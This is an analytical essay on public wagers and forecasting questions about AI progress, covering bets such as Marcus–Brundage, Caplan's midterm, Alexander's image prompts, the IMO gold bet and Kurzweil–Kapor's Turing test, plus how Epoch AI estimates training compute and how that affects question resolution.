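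The result will therefore test Brundage's confidence much more severely than Marcus's doubt. If AI does only seven tasks, Brundage will have lost in a way he considered very unlikely, whereas if it does eight, Marcus may still have made a reasonable bet. In a note added to the post, the two men said that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Marcus made a firmer forecast elsewhere, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

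Brundage's position was bolder than it looks from the 10:1 odds. He can miss two tasks and still win, so even if AI does the seven others, it must also write the Pulitzer-level books, write the Oscar-level screenplays or make the Nobel-level discoveries. Suppose the seven others are certain and each of these three feats has the same independent chance, q. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^3, which reaches the 91 percent he needs to break even only when q is about 55 percent. The required q is higher if any of the other seven tasks is in doubt or if the three feats tend to succeed or fail together.

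In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent. If those probabilities were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000, and a fair bet would have required Marcus to stake almost five dollars for each of Brundage's. The forecast is almost two years old and predates nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to the odds now.

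At the same time, Metaculus forecasters put a 96 percent chance on AI achieving more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. They gave 99 percent to reading a novel and 90 percent to converting proofs. They expected Marcus to beat Brundage but to be wrong about what AI could do by 2029, probably mainly because the 2029 list was easier and had a later deadline.

In other bets, the sceptics have to be confident. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager agreed on X in August 2026 about whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At these stakes, both sides break even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side can therefore accept the bet even if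 they think explosive growth is unlikely, but Moll's side must be at least 80 percent sure that it won't happen. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession doesn't count.

The spending claim has its own bet. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, and they state the implied probability themselves, 16.67 percent. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus, and he bet against a crash.) A crash requires two of three events:

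- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million
- Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter

For Remmelt to win, at least one of the two AI companies would have to fall below its limit. Since their combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026, Remmelt has almost certainly lost. AI investment could have fallen sharply without meeting these criteria, so the result is evidence against a collapse but not against a slowdown.

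### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain basically "normal" until 14 February 2029. He wanted to pin down believers in rapid change with economic data, arguing that unemployment, GDP and wages are measurable, whereas vague terms such as AGI let people keep changing what counts. The economist Arnold Kling quotes this reasoning in *AI and the Economy*.

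DeBoer set 17 conditions and would lose if any of them failed. For example, unemployment must not exceed 18 percent, and the S&P 500 share index must not fall by more than 60 percent. The Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 60 percent chance that month. Traders there also bet on each condition separately, and they thought the unemployment and S&P 500 conditions were among the most likely to fail.

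| Condition | Chance that it holds |
| --- | --- |
| GDP stays between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers falls by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Labour productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three years | 78% |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

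If these five conditions were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 34 percent, well below the 60 percent for all 17. The two figures are consistent only if the conditions tend to fail together, as they would in a general upheaval, though prices on small markets can also be inconsistent with one another.

The condition on jobs is the weakest part of the offer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into a few broad groups and hundreds of narrow occupations, and deBoer did not specify which he meant by "category". One trader pointed out that interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable to AI. Kling warned that some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Under the narrow reading, deBoer could lose because of one small occupation, even if the rest of the economy hardly changed.

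Most of the other limits are so wide that deBoer could win even if the economy changed radically. For example, GDP could grow by 10 percent a year for three years without breaking his limit. A trader on Manifold complained that either side could therefore win in a world that better fitted the other's view. Replying to similar criticism under Kling's post, deBoer wrote that unemployment had reached 15 percent about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set thresholds that a similar disaster would not breach.

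Others have agreed on much tighter limits. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a signed bet on whether US unemployment will average more than 8 percent in 2027. Grilo donates $2,000 if it does, and Manheim donates $1,000 if it doesn't, so Manheim breaks even at a probability of one third. But an ordinary recession could also push unemployment that high, so a win for Manheim would be hard to attribute to AI.

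Alexander did not accept deBoer's date. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (precariatmusings, 2026) quotes his reply that his median for AGI was the early 2030s, that the economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would take the same bet for 2036. DeBoer saw this as a retreat. According to *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview with him, he thought AI's boosters made extravagant claims and then asked for more time when challenged. The two had not agreed on terms by 18 February.

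Alexander's later writing suggests that he had good reason to refuse deBoer's bet. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He then expects a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of that work, and gives only a 25 percent chance that the gap will last less than three years. If the gap's length is independent of when AI reaches that ability, the chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by early 2029 is below 10 percent. One of deBoer's limits could be breached well before AI does that much work, but someone with these forecasts would still have little reason to bet at even odds. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, which has a much faster timeline, so deBoer understandably expected him to accept.

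The proposed bet tests the AGI claim only indirectly, because its outcome also depends on how fast businesses adopt AI. If a company built AGI in 2028 and employers took five years to use it widely, deBoer would probably win.

### The Turing test bet for 2029

The oldest open bet dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. In the test, a judge chats by text with people and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) lists a stake of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Because the sum is the same either way, to take the bet each man only had to think he was more likely than not to be right.

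Alan Turing left the details of his test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a protocol, which Kurzweil (2002) describes in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take one seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose a neutral third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", people the judges don't know who try to come across as human. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Each test session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may invent life stories.

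The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. Even a machine that the judges could not tell apart from the foils would often fail the ranking condition by chance, because it has to finish in the upper half or tie for a place there. The rules don't specify whether the computer must pass every trial or only one, so the committee would have to decide.

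Such detail helps to rule out weak claims. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil published a transcript of his own chat with the bot and found it lacking, though a recognised pass would have won him the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to Metaculus users, and in October 2025, 525 of them together put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 percent. One trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules, though the trader thinks one of the men might concede instead. An AI could also give itself away by being too clever. A Kapor win for either reason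 would not show that the AI lacked intelligence.

The Turing test bet is relevant to the AGI claim because a pass would show human-level ability in conversation. The bet is poor evidence about scaling, though, because Kurzweil can win with any non-biological machine, whether its abilities come from more compute or a different method.

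## What did the settled bets settle?

The side that expected faster progress has won, or almost certainly will win, four public contests about AI that began between 2021 and 2023. Two researchers conceded a bet on seven milestones, an economist admitted that he would probably lose a bet on his own exams, and the blogger Scott Alexander won a bet on image models. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which two well-known forecasters had thought unlikely. The results show that AI could do particular things by particular dates, but they show little about why, since only one contest's terms include training compute.

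### Seven milestones

An April 2022 forum post estimated a more than 30 percent chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of ability within three to seven years. The AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this far too high and offered a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. The odds were even for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or three to one in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B., a forum user, took the first version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500.

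That November Barnett went back over the milestones and found fault with six of them.

| Milestone | What Barnett later thought |
| --- | --- |
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10^30 FLOP, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Lost if compute kept doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
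| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | The test accepted some incorrect programs |
| A gold medal at the IMO | He may have relied on an exaggerated view of its difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a good choice |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles from Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

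On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett admitted that he had not extrapolated past trends. Those trends implied that he and Tamay would lose unless progress slowed a lot, so the two had unintentionally bet that it would nearly stop. For example, another three and a half years of doubling every six months would have multiplied the compute of the largest runs by 128.

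Few people took the offer, and readers disagreed about what that showed. At three to one, the bet made sense only for someone who thought AI had at least a 75 percent chance of reaching two milestones by 2030. The post that provoked the bet had claimed only 30 percent, so its supporters could decline without contradicting themselves. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that anyone who thought AGI might be near should find them very likely. A critic answered that an AI might become a dictator before it could wash dishes. The return was also unattractive, since even a taker certain of winning the 2030 bet would have earned less than 4 percent a year.

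In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model solved about half of the MATH problems, and Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50 percent. He had just looked through the dataset, and his first conclusion was that MATH was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. An opponent offered a second bet with something harder in place of MATH, but Barnett declined, saying that he had been too careless the first time.

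Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that AI had reached two of the bet's milestones. GPT-4 averaged above 80 percent on MMLU, but the bet required that score on every task. One reader thought a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might satisfy the compute milestone, but Barnett explained that the money had to be spent on a single training run. He said he was thinking of paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory.

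His concession was therefore a forecast, probably a correct one. AI reached the olympiad milestone in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' estimates for the hardest part of MATH suggest that it also reached the MATH milestone.

Barnett also moved his broader AI forecasts earlier. *Updating my AI timelines*, which he published in December 2022, gives a median date of 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent in a year. His reasons for the earlier date include having underestimated the returns to scaling and how quickly companies might raise their training budgets. He later explained that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that does very well on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life.

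### Caplan's midterm

While losing that bet, Barnett made another on the opposite side, against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan had given ChatGPT the autumn 2022 midterm from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

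By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI may take each exam once, and Caplan will mark the answers on the scale he uses for students. Barnett wins if the AI gets at least an A− on five of the six. Each bet $500, and Barnett paid his stake in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

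Three months later a reader ran the same midterm through GPT-4. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave it 73 points out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. An A started at 60. GPT-4 misjudged two of the six true-or-false questions, one because it failed to apply basic supply and demand. Caplan wrote that a C that year and a B in three years would not have surprised him, and he admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. If the six exam results are independent, that means he gave AI roughly a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam.

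Caplan had suspected that his published answers were in GPT-4's training data. In April 2023 he gave it an exam from a new course with no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked GPT-4's answers to the original midterm himself and also gave an A, but he was not yet sure that existing AI could win the bet.

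Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a very different result. He reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his second-year course. Whether a claim that AI could pass economics exams was true that spring therefore depended on who wrote the exam. Caplan and Barnett avoided this problem by naming the exams and the marker, though the marker is one of the bettors.

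Of the four contests, this one comes closest to testing scaling. GPT-4's loss was only modestly lower than that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but GPT-4 got an A where GPT-3.5 got a D. The two models may have differed in data and post-training as well as compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from compute.

### Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022, image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. A reader named Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, and the two bet $100.

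Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025 the best image model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if it got at least one picture "correct in every particular" for three of them. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement. One prompt asked for a woman in a library, in the style of stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key carried by the raven. Another asked for a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail.

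The test is easier than it looks because the model gets ten attempts per prompt. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one correct picture in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). If the five prompts are equally hard and their results are independent, that model would pass the test 77 percent of the time.

| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
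| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 (same pictures) | Google's Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, confirmed by Branwen | 5 |

Alexander claimed victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), taking Imagen's pictures as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his professional labellers judge the pictures. They accepted only the one of a cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the supposedly red basketball was closer to orange. *Edwin Chen*, an archive page of Alexander's remarks, reproduces his retraction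 and his apology to Vitor.

Metaculus forecasters made the same mistake. On the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance at 90 percent, but the best model of 2023 fell one prompt short. Graders still disagreed in late 2024, when one forum user's *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four prompts and Alexander credited it with three. ChatGPT 4o ended the argument by drawing all five scenes on the first attempt. Alexander won under the bet's terms, but his original estimate of a few months was off by about two years.

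Surge AI presented the bet as a contest between Gary Marcus's view, that AI needs fundamentally new approaches, and the scaling hypothesis, that bigger but similar models would fix the errors. The terms allowed the best model of any size or design, so the result couldn't show which view was right.

Alexander drew a much wider conclusion from the bet, arguing that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and real understanding, only shallower and deeper patterns, though he also reported that GPT-4o had failed a more complicated prompt. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, but accused him of proving a mild claim and then declaring victory on a larger one, that AI had mastered this kind of composition. He added that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid.

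### Gold at the olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects before the most dangerous systems arrive, while Yudkowsky thinks a sudden jump is more likely. In November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be resolved soon.

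In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. They staked only credibility. Since Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, a gold medal doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement, which is one bit of evidence. Without a gold medal, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit.

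In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions of the company's test.

| What the two men discussed | What happened in July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Gold at an olympiad by 2025 | Both companies' models scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold |
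| Contest time limits | Two sessions of four and a half hours |
| An AI built before the contest | Both models were unreleased, so outsiders had to trust the companies |
| Publicly released code, which the original challenge required and Yudkowsky set aside | Neither company released its model's code |
| Solving the hardest problem | Neither model solved problem 6 |

The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas readers in 2022 had mostly imagined specialised programs that would search for proofs a computer could check. One reader, who had served on the jury of a harder competition, warned that such a program might score 35 points on a favourable set of problems and still be unable to solve a hard combinatorics problem. The 2025 models were general language models rather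 than specialised programs, but they also scored 35 and missed a combinatorics problem.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem, though partly because of how he had defined it. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard and solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Under his rule, the hardest problem was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if that one was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were in 2024. The systems failed problem 3. They also took up to three days to solve some of the problems they did solve.

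The wording of the gold forecast also caused confusion. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, so on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano clarified that he meant an AI built before the contest. Traders argued over whether a later model could count by solving the 2024 problems. The market would resolve yes if either man acknowledged success, and Christiano did so after the July results. Soon after opening in 2022, the market stood at 58 percent, much closer to the outcome than either man's forecast.

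Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would tell him little about whether progress is continuous. There was almost no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in it. Still, he said gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent.

By 2025 companies had greatly increased their investment in mathematical reasoning, and AI had reached silver a year before gold. A forum post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, argues that the result could have been predicted from METR's time-horizon trend. It put the horizon at the time at 180 minutes, while contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. This is weak evidence, because the post was written after the result and METR mostly measures software tasks. If the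 post is right, however, gold arrived on a smooth trend, as Christiano's general view would suggest, and he misjudged how far the trend would get by 2025.

### Keeping a wider view after losing

Criteria this narrow produced clear results, though not always quickly. GPT-4 got its first A within the first three months of a six-year bet, and Barnett conceded almost three years early. The pictures and the olympiad gold came just before their deadlines, and people who expected the pictures sooner were wrong twice. The settled bets also overrepresent tasks with public examples and a clear pass mark, which developers can train for. Barnett still defended his dishwashing robot, and bets on harder tasks, such as the one between Marcus and Miles Brundage, are still open.

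*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another olympiad bet, in which the sceptic, Michael Vassar, asked how winning such bets could make people change their minds. In principle, losing a bet should change someone's wider view only to the extent that the view made the outcome unlikely. Barnett had written in April 2022, before he lost, that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and having a large economic effect. He could therefore lose a bet about benchmarks and still expect slow economic change, but he moved his date for that change by more than twenty years anyway. Christiano published his new probabilities before the result, which made it hard for him to play down its significance afterwards.

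Caplan instead gave up the argument but kept the bet. This was also reasonable, because the bet depends on six future marks and he might still win it by luck.

A loser who keeps the wider view is being evasive if they decide that a test was too easy only after AI has passed it, and then offer no harder one. Barnett came close to this in 2022, when he dismissed the progress on MATH and turned down a second bet. One badly chosen test can be an accident, but when six out of seven turn out to be too easy, the person who chose them has probably misjudged what is hard for AI, and that judgement is usually part of the case for expecting slow progress. Barnett accepted as much when he called almost all his predictions poorly reasoned.

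Marcus's position is harder to classify because he was not a party to Alexander's bet. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader accused him of moving the goalposts, since new models could answer the reasoning questions he had once used against GPT-2. Marcus replied that developers can train on published examples, which makes them a poor test of general ability. This is a fair objection to five prompts that had been public for three years, but sceptics can raise it against any published test, so they need to say in advance what they would accept as evidence of general ability.

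Another reader tried altered versions of Marcus's picture prompts. ChatGPT stacked coloured blocks correctly and drew a horse riding a cowboy, but it made many errors when drawing a woman writing left-handed and a watch showing 3:20. Marcus said AI had only "kinda sorta" solved his harder image challenges, which matches this mixed result. He had already agreed on ten written tasks with Brundage, so he will find it harder to dismiss those afterwards.

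## What can questions about training compute and model releases show?

Questions about training compute can show whether developers keep using more compute to train their largest models, but not whether the extra compute makes the models better. Training compute is also getting harder to measure, because companies rarely publish it, so most questions rely on estimates by Epoch AI. Questions about release dates show even less, because a company can withhold a finished model and give any model any name.

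### What the questions ask

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform run by the US research institute RAND, has one of the most carefully worded compute questions, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Forecasters estimate separately how likely American and other developers are to train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. That threshold was about twice the largest published estimate of training compute when the question opened. The question resolves on the developer's own statement or, if there is none, on Epoch AI's estimate. In December 2025, forecasters gave American developers an 81 percent chance and developers elsewhere 55 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

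Metaculus has run two versions of a question about maximum training compute. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) was about the compute developers had actually used, measured in petaFLOPS-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). Metaculus resolved it for two dates at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.7 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The later version, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), requires only the highest estimate. That wording is safer because Metaculus can resolve the question without establishing the true figure.

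On Manifold, users write their own questions and usually settle them too. Traders are betting on whether the media will report a training run in China above 10^26 FLOP before 2027. *End of pre-training era for language models* asks whether, before 2026, any leading language model will have received more compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The question counts all reinforcement learning as fine-tuning.

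| Question | Deadline | What decides it | Forecast | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND: a model above 10^27 FLOP | 31 May 2027 | Developer's statement, otherwise Epoch AI's estimate | 81% for the US, 55% elsewhere (December 2025) | Open |
| Metaculus: highest estimated compute | Several years | A published estimate | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (July 2025) | Open |
| Metaculus: US government deems a model above 10^26 FLOP | End of 2025 | A finding by the government | 90% | Annulled |
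| Manifold: a run above 10^26 FLOP in China | End of 2026 | Credible media reports | 71% (April 2026) | Open |
| Manifold: more fine-tuning than pretraining | End of 2025 | The market's creator | 37% (March 2026) | Reopened |

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) had the highest forecast in the table, but it depended on officials having some reason to judge a model's compute. Metaculus annulled it on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. In February, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more compute than that.

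The creator of the fine-tuning market reopened it in January 2026 because the deadline had passed and nobody could show whether the criterion had been met. One trader suggested that Grok 4 had met it, based on a figure xAI had published, but called this "pretty weak evidence". If this is still unclear at the end of 2026, the creator will cancel the market.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

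When a company publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can count the operations, as with Marin's models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers this method where the details exist. For closed models, outsiders usually start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of the time waiting for memory and for one another. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who described the method in 2022, recommended assuming 30 percent for large language models, and Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50 percent as typical. For example, OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30 percent utilisation, that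 comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The estimate for Grok 4 needs more guesswork. Epoch AI puts its training at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and $490 million. It got these numbers from known details about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit numbers, and the chip is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers. The same chip-hours could therefore mean any of these totals:

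| Utilisation | 8-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Epoch AI's published figure is about 5 × 10^26. The highest total in the table is more than three times the lowest, without allowing for error in the chip-hours.

If the hardware is also unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the closed model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven cases it reports, the estimate put the model on the wrong side of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 ×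 10^25.

Estimates of this kind can't be used to test whether scaling continues. They assume that a model gets the usual benefit from its compute, so if a company trained an enormous model and got little for it, the method would underestimate the model's compute and the slowdown wouldn't show. Epoch AI itself advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on inference compute, so its 2025 list gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

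### When the estimator decides the answer

Epoch AI rates each estimate by how far off it might be. The ranges are 90 percent intervals, so the true value has about a 5 percent chance of being below the range. The last column assumes that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

| Rating | Range | Estimate needed to be 95% sure that a model passed a threshold | Chance that a model recorded at 1.5 times the threshold really passed it |
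| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Threefold either way | 3 times the threshold | 73% |
| Likely | Tenfold either way | 10 times the threshold | 61% |
| Speculative | 31-fold either way | 31 times the threshold | 58% |

If a question had asked whether Anthropic would release a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP by the middle of 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 would have resolved it yes. Epoch AI records the model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and rates that figure "speculative". But its note on the figure says that Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26. Another analyst with the same evidence could reasonably have estimated 9 × 10^25, and the question would have resolved no.

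Under RAND's rules, Epoch AI's confidence ratings "will not affect resolution". This prevents arguments over wide ranges, but forecasters are then predicting what Epoch AI will write in its database. A well-informed forecaster might be sure that a company had passed 10^27 FLOP and still lose because Epoch AI recorded an estimate of 9 × 10^26.

Epoch AI's own figures can imply different amounts of training compute for the same model. Its 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently estimated from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as a rough cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At the price per operation implied by the Grok 4 estimate, that amount would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although OpenAI's and xAI's hardware prices may have differed. A question with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore resolve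 no based on the list and yes based on the cost. A gap like this would be expected if GPT-4.5 got less from its compute than other models did.

The RAND question is void if new information shows that a model published before September 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP, so a revision to an old estimate could cancel it. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and it would have reached 10^27 FLOP if xAI had trained it in 8-bit numbers at 57 percent utilisation. This would double the estimate of its training compute, a correction well within Epoch AI's narrowest range.

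There is also some doubt about which operations count toward training compute. Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's total but records fine-tuning in a separate column, and it distinguishes the two partly by how the developer describes them. This distinction made little difference when post-training was a hundredth of the total, but it could now determine whether a model that went through a lot of reinforcement learning passes a threshold.

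Forecasts of how many large models will exist have the same weakness. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. But Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and there are 22 more that it thinks are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. If all 22 belonged on the list, the count would be two thirds higher. Whoever settles a question about the number of large models will have to decide whether to count the doubtful ones.

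Rules that don't use Epoch AI's estimates also have problems. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* requires a media report with a valid calculation of the compute, so the resolver has to judge whether a journalist's calculation is good enough. RAND's rules would have settled the question, because Epoch AI's list already had four Chinese models above that level in 2025.

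### The record since Grok 4

In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If frontier training compute had kept growing fivefold a year since that release, the largest run would have used more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed, or companies stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate the compute of their largest runs.

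The public record doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Some outside commentators guess that the largest closed models of 2026 were trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, but their guesses don't count under RAND's rules. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, lists new work up to November 2026 on chip sales, data centres and company spending, but no compute figure for a closed model released that year.

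If this continues, RAND's question could resolve as no for lack of evidence. The administrators have promised to wait for Epoch AI's estimate when a developer doesn't disclose its training compute. Read literally, the rules let them consult other experts only if Epoch AI stops publishing compute estimates altogether. The rules don't cover the more likely case, in which Epoch AI keeps publishing estimates for open models but has too little information to estimate the largest closed ones. A sceptic could then cite the no as proof that training runs had stopped growing.

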